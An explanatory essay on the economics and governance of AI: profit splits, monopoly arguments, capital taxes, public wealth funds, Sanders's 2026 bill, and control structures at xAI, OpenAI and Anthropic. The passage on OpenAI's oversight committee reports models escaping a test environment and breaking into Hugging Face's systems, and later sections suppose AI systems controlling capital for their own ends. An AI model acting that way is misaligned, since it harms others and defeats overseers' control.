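Much of the money from these sales can go to the cloud company. Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners about half of the gross profit, which is the revenue left after the cost of running the model. If a customer pays $100 and running the model costs $40, the cloud company gets the $40 and half of the remaining $60. Anthropic keeps $30, which has to cover its researchers and the training of its next model.

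A single company can also operate in several layers. Google designs its own chips, owns more AI compute than any other company, rents some of it to Anthropic, and develops models that compete with Anthropic's. Google's chips weaken Nvidia's hold on the market because Google doesn't depend on Nvidia, but renting compute to Anthropic gives Google influence over a rival's costs.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

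A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split it into Q1 and Q2, the condition is:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering all customers' requests costs $5 billion. One firm can serve everyone for $6 billion. Two firms would spend $7 billion in total, because each would have to train a model. The market meets the definition of a natural monopoly, but a second firm adds only 17% to total costs, and competition could easily be worth that much to customers. If answering the requests cost just $100 million, a second firm would nearly double total costs.

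Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find fierce competition among the leading developers but expect the economics to favor concentration later. Computing power, data and skilled staff cost a lot, and a large developer can spread those costs over more customers and products. One risk is that the market could tip, turning a modest lead into lasting dominance. Another is vertical integration, in which a model developer merges with suppliers of chips or data, or with firms that sell AI products. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft, also points to data that newcomers can't get. An estimated 79% of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collection software by 2024, while Google, Microsoft and Meta had huge data collections of their own.

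Goldstein and Salib reply that the market for AI models looks nothing like a monopoly. Within about three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model. In 2017, Google had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models, yet two startups overtook it. Prices have also fallen. During 2025, the price of sending a million tokens (pieces of words) to OpenAI's leading model dropped from $10 to $1.25, even though the newer model was better.

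Their main argument is that following the leader costs much less than leading. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one in late 2024 for just over $5 million, though this leaves out the research that made the low cost possible. Two features of the technology help followers:

- The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two.
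- Extra computing power brings diminishing improvements. If ten times as much compute reduces a model's errors by 11%, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute makes only about 12% more errors.

Goldstein and Salib say that a model as good as the leader's is cheap to train six months later. But at their own halving rate, the cost would have fallen by only about 40% by then. Followers that trail by six months must be saving money in other ways, such as accepting a slightly worse model or training on the leader's outputs.

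Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having more users gives a developer a lasting advantage. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct ones. This requires well-designed problems more than records of customers' conversations. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again for jobs that a model can learn only in the real world, such as an electrician's.

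Models that anyone can download limit what the leading AI developers can charge. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says he would pay ten times today's prices for AI, and worries that a few developers could collect the difference if good downloadable models stopped appearing. Downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so a leading developer can charge high prices only for work that last year's models couldn't do. That could still make the developer very rich if customers always want the newest abilities.

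### What 2026 shows

Staying at the frontier costs far more than one training run, because developers also pay for experiments and failed attempts. Goldstein and Salib compare a $1 billion run with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion and conclude that fixed costs are modest. But Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, mostly on research and training, when its revenue was $4.5 billion. Its research and training compute therefore cost at least three-quarters of its revenue.

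Customers have been willing to pay for the best models even though cheaper ones exist. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

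A firm with market power can still run an operating loss if it spends heavily on future products. But Anthropic's explanation of the loss suggests that suppliers of computing power took much of the money. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data center capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. In *No, Anthropic won't be the only company left*, Forward Future, like Growiec and colleagues, expects scarce inputs such as chips to earn more than easily copied models.

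The same spending may keep new rivals out. Fortune reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and few startups could sign contracts on that scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, if they started at 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. They may not be able to afford such growth, since the industry's investment in chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

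On this evidence, Goldstein and Salib are right about older models, which quickly become cheap, while Korinek and Vipra's concerns apply better to frontier models. Neither argument shows who will get the profits. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models and agree that chips and cloud computing are considerably more concentrated. In *How to Count AIs*, they and Yonathan Arbel see a good chance that, without new policies, the returns from automating work will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology.

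### How much innovators usually keep

History suggests that innovators keep little of the value they create. In a 2004 study of the US economy from 1948 to 2001, William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2% of the total benefit to society. Consumers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products. Similarly, people who bought and sold goods carried by rail gained more than the railroads' owners did.

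Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI developers keep even less. In their scenario, the world economy grows from $110 trillion a year to $672 trillion by 2045, and four developers each earn $10 trillion in revenue. Fierce competition holds their profit margins to 1%, as in a grocery store, so together they make $400 billion in profit, or 0.07% of the extra output. If they kept 2% of that output, as in Nordhaus's estimate, they would make about $11 trillion a year, so even a small percentage could produce enormous fortunes.

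AI developers might also keep a larger share of the returns than earlier innovators did. Rivals can buy a machine and take it apart, but a developer that rents out access to a model can keep the model secret. The developer could also keep its best model for its own use and compete with its customers. For example, Larkfield's supplier could open an insurance company instead of selling Larkfield claims software.

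Low prices also help only people who have money to spend. In the period Nordhaus studied, most consumers earned wages, and those wages generally rose as technology improved. If full automation took away most people's wages, they would need another source of income to buy even cheap goods. Nordhaus's 2% estimate covers only innovators' profits, so other owners of capital could still gain a great deal.

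### Countries that own little AI capital

US companies own most of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which does not count smuggled chips. *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the bank MUFG, estimates China's share at 15%, the United States' at 75% and the European Union's at less than 5%. In both estimates, the rest of the world has only a small share.

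If an American company builds a data center in a poor country, the host country may collect taxes and its residents may earn some wages, but the profits go to the company's shareholders.

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who produced little because they lacked modern equipment and methods. A clothing company could install the latest sewing machines in a low-wage country, train local people and produce far more per worker than before. Wages rose as more companies did the same. Rich countries already had the best equipment, so they could grow only as fast as technology improved.

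Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that this process would end if machines could readily replace workers, because low wages would no longer attract investment. Suppose robots do all the work and belong to local people. If one country has $200,000 of capital per person, another has $20,000, and both earn a 10% return, their average incomes are $20,000 and $2,000. If both save the same fraction, the first stays ten times as rich as the second however fast they grow. The gap widens if the richer country saves more or earns a higher return.

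Natural resources would help some countries. American firms are building data centers in the Gulf states because energy is plentiful there. But resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

This prediction is about relative income, and people in poor countries could still become much better off in absolute terms. A village without a doctor would benefit from cheap medical advice even if a foreign company owned the model. Downloadable models could help too, although someone still has to own or rent the chips that run them. Catch-up growth could also continue as long as important work needs people. A country with many low-paid workers and few machines has the most to lose if full automation arrives before it has built its own capital.

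## Taxes, transfers and public ownership

A government that wants to spread the returns on AI more widely can tax the people who own AI capital, or it can give some of that capital to other people. The two approaches can produce the same incomes but leave different people in control of the companies.

### Moving income or moving ownership

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment of the same amount to everyone. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has adopted one permanently, though trials have generally found only limited effects on how much people work. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of productive assets and the income from them. A public wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns on the public's behalf. If it pays everyone an equal dividend, it works as a form of universal basic capital, but a government can also spend the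 earnings on schools or hospitals.

In a hypothetical economy of ten people, machines do all the work and capital earns 100 a year. One person owns 91% of the capital and receives 91, and the other nine receive 1 each. The government taxes this income at 40% and pays out the proceeds equally, so everyone gets 4. The richest person keeps 54.6 after tax and ends up with 58.6. Each of the others keeps 0.6 and ends up with 4.6.

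Now suppose the government moves 40% of everyone's capital into a public fund instead, and the fund pays its earnings out equally. The richest person's remaining capital earns 54.6 and the fund pays 4, which again makes 58.6. The others again get 4.6. If each share carries one vote, though, control of the companies changes:

| | No policy | 40% tax | 40% fund | 50% fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest person's income | 91 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 50.5 |
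| Each other person's income | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Richest person's votes | 91% | 91% | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| Fund's votes | 0% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The tax leaves the richest person with 91% of the votes. The 40% fund still leaves that person with a majority, and the fund would need slightly more than 45% of the capital to end that majority. A fund of non-voting shares would change control no more than the tax does.

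A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to share extreme profits. For example, an AI developer might promise to give away half of any annual profit above $1 trillion. Companies may agree to this easily while such profits are far away, because the promise costs them almost nothing then. But it must still bind the company later, when breaking it would save hundreds of billions of dollars.

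In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend wealth funds, universal basic capital and windfall clauses to prepare for an economy that needs less labor. They see shared ownership as a kind of insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should become valuable just as governments lose revenue from taxes on wages.

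### Which instruments keep working

Growiec and colleagues compare the main instruments in the model described earlier, in which the owners of physical capital eventually receive nearly all income if AI can do every essential task. They assume the government pays out any tax revenue equally. The table gives their long-run results.

| Instrument | How it works | Changes ownership? | Effect on income inequality |
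|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Everyone gets an equal stake in firms | Yes | Lowers it |
| Capital, compute or robot tax | Owners pay tax on their capital, chips or robots | No | Lowers it |
| Compute and robot permits | Firms buy permission before they build | No | Lowers it |
| Land or energy tax | Landowners and energy users pay | No | Lowers it, less reliably |
| Consumption tax | People pay when they spend | No | Lowers it, less reliably |
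| Token tax | AI companies or their customers pay for the text a model processes | No | None |

Universal basic capital has the advantage of growing with the economy. If capital income in the ten-person economy rose from 100 to 1,000, a fixed basic income would stay at 4, while the 40% fund would pay everyone 40. A government could get the same result by tying the basic income to capital income, but the owners would then have a reason to lobby for slower increases, and to hide their capital or move it abroad.

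People must not be able to sell their universal basic capital. If they could, those who needed cash would sell to those who had it, and ownership would become concentrated again.

Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose that countries cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". The permits would work much like a tax on capital but would be harder to evade because firms would pay before building anything.

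A token tax might reduce inequality even more than a capital tax at first, because so few people own AI software. The effect fades because software's share of income shrinks in this model, and the tax doesn't apply to the chips and robots that generate the rest. A 40% tax on software income would raise 4% of all income if software's share were 10%, but only 0.4% if that share fell to 1%.

If a developer had no close rivals and kept its fees high, a token tax would keep raising money. But the developer might find ways to avoid the tax. For example, if it also owned the chips, it could charge very little for tokens and a lot for computing power.

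Growiec and colleagues also claim that a basic income is neutral for inequality, apart from the effects of the tax that pays for it. Whether that is true depends on how inequality is measured. Suppose each person in the original ten-person economy gets 4 from outside it, so that none of them pays for it. The richest person then has 95 and each of the others has 5. The gap is still 90, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is still 729. But the ratio of the richest person's income to each of the others' falls from 91 to 19, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.81 to 0.58.

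Growiec and colleagues accept in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would change "slightly", but in this example it changes a lot. Their own formulas also divide each person's income by the average before taking the variance. By that measure, the payment cuts inequality roughly in half because it raises average income from 10 to 14.

### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood prefer a different tax. They start from the fact that governments rely heavily on taxing wages, which would raise little if most income went to capital. In their model, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

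Maximum revenue = s / (1 + es)

Here s is labor's share of income, and e measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If e is 0.5, the maximum is 49% of output when labor's share is 65%, and 9.5% when it is 10%.

They would replace much of this revenue with a consumption tax, because it raises money without discouraging saving. Suppose a saver has $100 and can earn 10% a year. Without taxes, she can spend $100 now or $110 next year. With a 25% sales tax, her money buys $80 worth of goods now or $88 next year, so waiting still gets her 10% more. With a 40% tax on capital income instead, she can spend $100 now or only $106 next year, so she has less reason to save.

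A consumption tax also taxes existing wealth when its owners spend it. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages and existing wealth. A 25% sales tax, for example, is equivalent to a 20% tax on both.

Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people, so a consumption tax falls harder on them unless the government returns the money through equal payments or taxes luxuries more. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all current US tax revenue would require a consumption tax of about 37.5%, before any new payments. Such high rates encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves at home. If these problems limit consumption taxes, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on capital income.

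Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when households buy them. A family's chatbot subscription would be taxed like any other purchase, while Larkfield's fee for claims software would be exempt. Taxes on chips and robots would discourage firms from investing in useful equipment, so Korinek and Lockwood mostly keep them for a later stage.

Growiec and colleagues ask which policies reduce inequality most, and their framework omits most of the ways people react to taxes. They therefore rank capital taxes higher than Korinek and Lockwood, who ask how to raise and redistribute money with the least damage to saving and investment. Both groups favor broader ownership of AI companies.

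The usual objection to taxing capital, that it discourages investment, does not apply to rents such as monopoly profits. A government can tax rents heavily if it can identify them, but that is hard when a technology is risky. Suppose ten startups each invest $1 billion, nine fail, and the tenth ends up worth $12 billion. The winner made a profit of $11 billion, but investors as a group earned only 20%. A tax that took most of the winner's profit would have left the group with a loss.

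### Harvesting from AI that owns capital

Consumption taxes stop working if AI's output no longer goes to human consumers. A few owners might have everything they want and reinvest nearly all their profits in more machines. AI systems might also control capital and use it for their own purposes. In both cases, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital directly.

They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. If people take a lot now, they have less to take later. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate is:

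Tax rate = 1 − b

b is the weight people put on consumption next year compared with consumption this year. If b is 0.96, the tax rate is 4%. If AI-owned capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year, people take 4.8 and leave 115.2 to keep growing. The 4% tax takes about a quarter of that year's growth because it applies to the whole stock of capital.

The 4% comes from a convenient assumption about how willing people are to wait. Under another standard assumption, with the same 20% growth, the best rate is about 11%, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to leave so much for the future.

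The calculation also assumes that governments can still collect taxes from AI systems that own most of the economy. Growiec and colleagues point out that if AI systems took all physical capital and ignored human property rights, redistribution policy would no longer matter.

### Investment, capital flight and international agreement

A tax on capital can hurt workers even if they receive all the revenue. In the earlier example based on Albrecht's reply, accumulation stopped when the return on machines fell to 8%, enough to cover 5% depreciation and pay savers 3%. Capital per worker was then 3.7 times its original level, and wages were 33% higher.

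With a 40% tax on returns after depreciation, savers would need to earn 5% before tax to keep 3%, so the hurdle return before tax and depreciation would rise to 10%. Capital per worker would stop growing at about 1.6 times its original level, and wages would rise by only 10%. Workers would earn less than without the tax, by about 15% of the economy's original output, while the tax would raise only about 10% of that output.

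This example assumes that people stop saving altogether if they earn less than 3% after tax. If they would accept a lower return, the tax does less damage. The wage argument also matters less as automation advances, and no longer applies if people stop earning wages. But the tax rate would still matter, because lower investment would leave less income to share.

A one-time transfer of existing capital avoids much of this problem because the machines already exist and investors keep the full return on new ones. But this works only if investors believe the government won't do it again. Korinek and Lockwood consider such transfers impractical for this reason and because owners would see them as expropriation.

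Owners can also move capital abroad. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to avoid many capital taxes through tax havens and creative accounting unless countries cooperate. A partial solution, proposed by M. B. Garman, is to base a company's contribution to a public fund on its sales within the country. The company would then owe the same amount wherever it had its headquarters, as long as it kept its customers. Governments can also tax land, which can't move, and electricity, which is easy to measure.

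These measures help countries that have AI companies or many wealthy customers much more than countries that own little AI capital. An American fund that paid dividends only to Americans could reduce inequality in the United States without narrowing the gap between countries. Closing that gap would require governments to share revenue across borders, which is much harder to agree on than a common minimum tax.

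### The US proposals of 2026

The US government already owns stakes in private companies. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) describes an $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the government special control rights. The government obtained the golden share as a condition of approving Nippon Steel's purchase of the company. From the 1950s until these investments, the government had typically owned such stakes only as part of temporary bailouts, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

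Three proposals would extend public ownership to AI companies:

| | Sanders's bill | Stake OpenAI discussed | President Trump's talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50% of each large AI company | 5% of each leading AI company | No public figure |
| Mechanism | Compulsory tax, which companies pay in new shares | Companies give shares to a public fund | Voluntary stakes |
| Voting rights | Yes, with seats on boards | Unclear | No public terms as of July 2026 |
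| Status | Referred to a Senate committee in June 2026 | Press reports in July 2026 | Reported talks |

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the fund. Whenever it later issued shares to employees or investors, it would give the fund an equal number.

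The fund would receive the same proportion of every class of shares. Suppose a founder held 64% of the votes in Larkfield's AI supplier through special shares. The founder would then hold 32% and the fund 50%, enough to block any decision that needed a majority. American Action Forum's *An end to AI competition* objects that the bill would override the boards and shareholders who normally have to approve new shares.

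Seven commissioners would cast the votes of Sanders's fund and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Their board representatives could put these goals ahead of profit, so the fund would have much more influence than an ordinary investor. It might also earn less. For example, a director who stopped a company from replacing its staff would protect their wages but could reduce everyone's dividend.

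Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, or more than $1,000 per person. A 5% stake in the same companies would be worth about $700 billion and pay about $100 per person each year. At today's valuations, neither payment would replace a wage.

A private company can pay the tax in shares without anyone estimating its value, because half of its shares are half of the company whatever it is worth. The shares would still have to be valued each year, because the fund pays out 5% of its value annually. For shares without a market price, the Treasury would use the latest sale, an appraisal or another reasonable method. Companies such as Google would also have to separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days, which means deciding what counts as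 the AI business in a company that uses AI in most of its products.

Finding the cash for the payout could be harder. The payout would come to about $350 billion a year, and the bill provides that no payout shall require the fund to sell shares. AI companies that reinvest their revenue pay little or nothing in dividends. If dividends didn't cover the payout, the fund would have to sell shares anyway, press companies to pay dividends, or pay out less than promised.

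According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, new companies would also have to make the transfer once their AI sales reached $200 million. Founders would therefore know in advance that they would have to give up half the company if it succeeded. The summary also describes rules against moving offshore, which would apply to a company still managed from the United States or one whose shareholders remained mostly the same.

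Senator Sanders's AI sovereign wealth fund bill has little chance of becoming law soon. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Companies or shareholders might also challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

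The smaller stakes would avoid some of these legal problems if companies agreed to them. Moon (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give the US government a 5% stake. Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with the industry. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials considered putting AI shares into a sovereign wealth fund or into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children. Shares in individual accounts would be closer to universal basic capital, though only for children with accounts.

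AI companies had already suggested public funds. American Action Forum's *AI brought to you by the feds* reports that OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper and might donate shares to start it. OpenAI described the fund as a way to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic also proposed sovereign wealth funds, partly to influence the industry's behavior. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, counts an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the industry's policy proposals. Sanders cites both companies in support of his bill, but endorsing a public fund does not mean agreeing to hand over half the company.

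*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A 5% stake would be a low price for giving the government reasons to protect them.

*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% supported forcing AI companies to hand 50% of their stock to a public wealth fund. The headline's term "public ownership" is vaguer than that proposal. The result shows support for a large transfer of shares, but does not by itself show how many people want government appointees to help run the companies.

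### What Alaska and Norway show

Supporters of an AI fund often point to Alaska and Norway, which both built funds from oil and gas revenue. Alaska's fund has more than $89 billion and pays residents a cash dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 dividends totaled less than 1% of the fund's value. State politicians decide how much to pay residents and how much to spend on public services, so a large fund does not guarantee residents a large or steady income. Congress would have similar discretion under Sanders's bill.

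Norway's oil fund doesn't pay dividends to individuals. The government uses part of the fund's expected return to help pay for its ordinary budget, so people benefit through public services and lower taxes. The fund invests only outside Norway, across thousands of companies, so a fall in one industry does limited damage and the government mostly avoids owning the companies it regulates at home. A US fund that held only American AI companies would be exposed to a fall in that one industry, and would make the government a part-owner of companies it regulates.

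*Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* (Leddy) reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute that the two funds started with money their governments had a clear right to, while an AI fund would start by taking shares that belong to someone else. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained their models on humanity's books, code, art and conversations.

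That is a serious argument for sharing the gains, but it doesn't clearly support a fund for Americans alone, because people all over the world wrote the training data. It also doesn't explain why the right share is 50%, since AI companies' value comes partly from chips, engineering and the risks investors took.

### A regulator that owns shares

DeHaven also objects that a government cannot be neutral toward AI companies it partly owns. It buys their products, taxes them and investigates them, and it can sue or subsidize them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which is worth $60 billion. A stake that size gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow. If a new safety rule reduced that company's value by 10%, the government would lose $6 billion on a 2% stake and $150 billion on a 50%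 stake.

Taxes create a similar conflict of interest. In the ten-person economy, the government collects 40 from capital whether it taxes the income or owns the shares, and in both cases it collects more when profits rise. Owning shares makes the conflict worse when the government holds stakes in some companies but not in their rivals, because it could then gain from a rule that hurt the rivals, even if the industry as a whole earned less.

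Under the safeguards in Sanders's bill, commissioners could not own shares in the AI companies it covers or have worked for one in the previous two years. The president could remove them only for specific failings, such as neglect of duty. The commission could not coordinate competing companies or use the fund to bail out a failing firm, and it would have to publish its votes at least every quarter.

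These rules address the commissioners' private interests and some abuses of their power, but they do less about the public's financial interest in its own dividend. Voters who received $1,000 a year from AI companies might, like the members of the customer-owned insurer, put their own payment first and oppose a safety rule that would cut it to $800. Members of Congress would then have to decide whether to vote for the rule.

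## When wealth becomes power over others

A government that owns shares in AI companies can still pass laws those companies dislike. Concentrated wealth becomes more dangerous when its owners can override the voters, courts and officials who are supposed to limit them.

### Defining extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favors, "including over the resistance of others", a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. Larkfield's founder has this kind of power over the retired teacher. She wants her claim paid, but the founder's managers don't want to pay it, and without an appeals desk they can refuse despite her objections.

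Power over a refused claim is a long way from power over a country. Stead and Hobbs describe extreme AI-driven power concentration as a situation that meets three conditions:

1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire a great deal of power, which may be economic, political, military or a hold over what people believe.
2. That actor severely disempowers a majority of people.
3. The arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

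An actor could meet the first condition without having the best AI model, either by controlling the chips or by combining ordinary AI with something others lack, such as a police force.

Three hard cases help test the definition. In the first, an AI company earns a fifth of its country's income, pays its taxes, and complies whenever it loses a lawsuit. It meets the first condition but not the other two, because people can still sue it and vote for laws that restrain it. But obeying the courts is weak evidence on its own that the law restrains the company, since a company that gets the laws it wants can easily obey them. A recent law that cost the company a lot of money would be stronger evidence.

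A government with a monopoly on advanced AI and the support of 70% of voters is harder to classify. Stead and Hobbs think concentrated power does harm only when someone uses it to disempower others. On a strict reading, this government does no harm until it loses an election and refuses to leave, when it may be too late to remove it. A better test is what would happen if its support fell to 30%. Voters could still remove it if the opposition could campaign, win and take over the AI systems. But if the police and army depended on AI that obeyed only the current leader, voters would already have lost that power, even if none of them had noticed.

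The last case is an AI supplier that no country can do without. It runs tax collection, hospital scheduling and military logistics for 60 governments, and has never threatened any of them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that such companies could deny a country access to software it depends on, which would be equivalent to calling a national strike. A government that expects this may give in to the supplier before it makes any threat. The supplier's power depends on how long a customer would need to switch and what it would lose in the meantime. It has much less power over a country that could move to a downloadable model in a month, with somewhat worse results, than over one that has dismissed its tax officials and lost their records. The supplier's home government can also restrain it by law or seize it, but the other 59 governments mostly can't.

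### Who controls the leading AI companies

A company that might one day hold this much power is only as accountable as the people who control it. Three leading AI developers separate control from ownership, as Larkfield does.

If a founder owns a fraction f of the shares, each with m votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote, the founder's portion of the votes is:

Founder's votes = mf / (mf + 1 − f)

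With ten votes per share, a founder needs only about 9.1% of the shares for a majority of the votes. Larkfield's founder, who owns 15%, could sell more than a third of that stake and still choose the board.

SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, also has a class of shares with ten votes each, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A later filing, *S-1/A#2*, estimated that Elon Musk would hold 82.3% of the votes after the company first sold shares to the public if the banks running the sale used their full option to buy extra shares. SpaceX announced that they did. Musk's stake in the company's value is much smaller. Fortune (2026) put it at 42% when an earlier estimate gave him 79% of the votes.

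Holders of the special shares also elect a majority of the board as a separate group, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. He holds most of those shares, so he can't be removed without his own vote. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (Council of Institutional Investors, 2026), a letter to the company, large pension funds and other investors objected that these rights had no time limit and asked for one share, one vote within seven years. They also objected to proposed rules that would send shareholders' disputes to arbitration if a specialized Texas court didn't hear them, ban group lawsuits, and require an owner to hold 3% of the company before suing on its behalf. Other shareholders have few ways to enforce Musk's legal obligations.

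Investors often accept such terms. In 2025, 41% of US companies going public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Technology companies with more than one class have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those returns may be a good reason to buy the shares, but they don't help people outside the company who want to restrain its founder.

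A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, although it owns only 26% of the shares. Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can require it to halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in 2025.

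The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that the company had not pushed back. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Except for Kolter, the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The committee is also made up of part-time directors, who can block a release only if they learn about a problem in time. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and the public still doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

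Lichtenberg describes a single Anthropic share, owned jointly by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they own. Each co-founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, but this would barely affect their control. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days.

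Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic designed the trust so that its five trustees would have no financial interest in the company. The trust could replace the chief executive through the directors it elects. But it can't decide other shareholder votes, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He thinks the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, after which the trust will.

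| | Who has control | What they can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | Choose the board and decide nearly all shareholder votes | Ordinary law; special votes end if he transfers the shares |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Replace any director; delay or halt a model | Nearly identical boards; no known oversight staff |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | Decide most shareholder votes | The trust elects most directors |
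| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most directors | Founders and employees together can overrule it |

These formal rights don't reflect a company's dependence on its suppliers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that several suppliers bought shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Google invested about $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of stock. Google and Amazon hold a class of shares that normally has no votes, but Anthropic would struggle to ignore companies that provide its computing power.

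One reason to concentrate control in a founder or a trust is that a board answering only to ordinary shareholders would find it hard to delay a profitable model for safety. But outsiders must then rely on the judgment of very few people. Angelo reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading such companies.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

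In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over who should set the terms for military use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human involvement.

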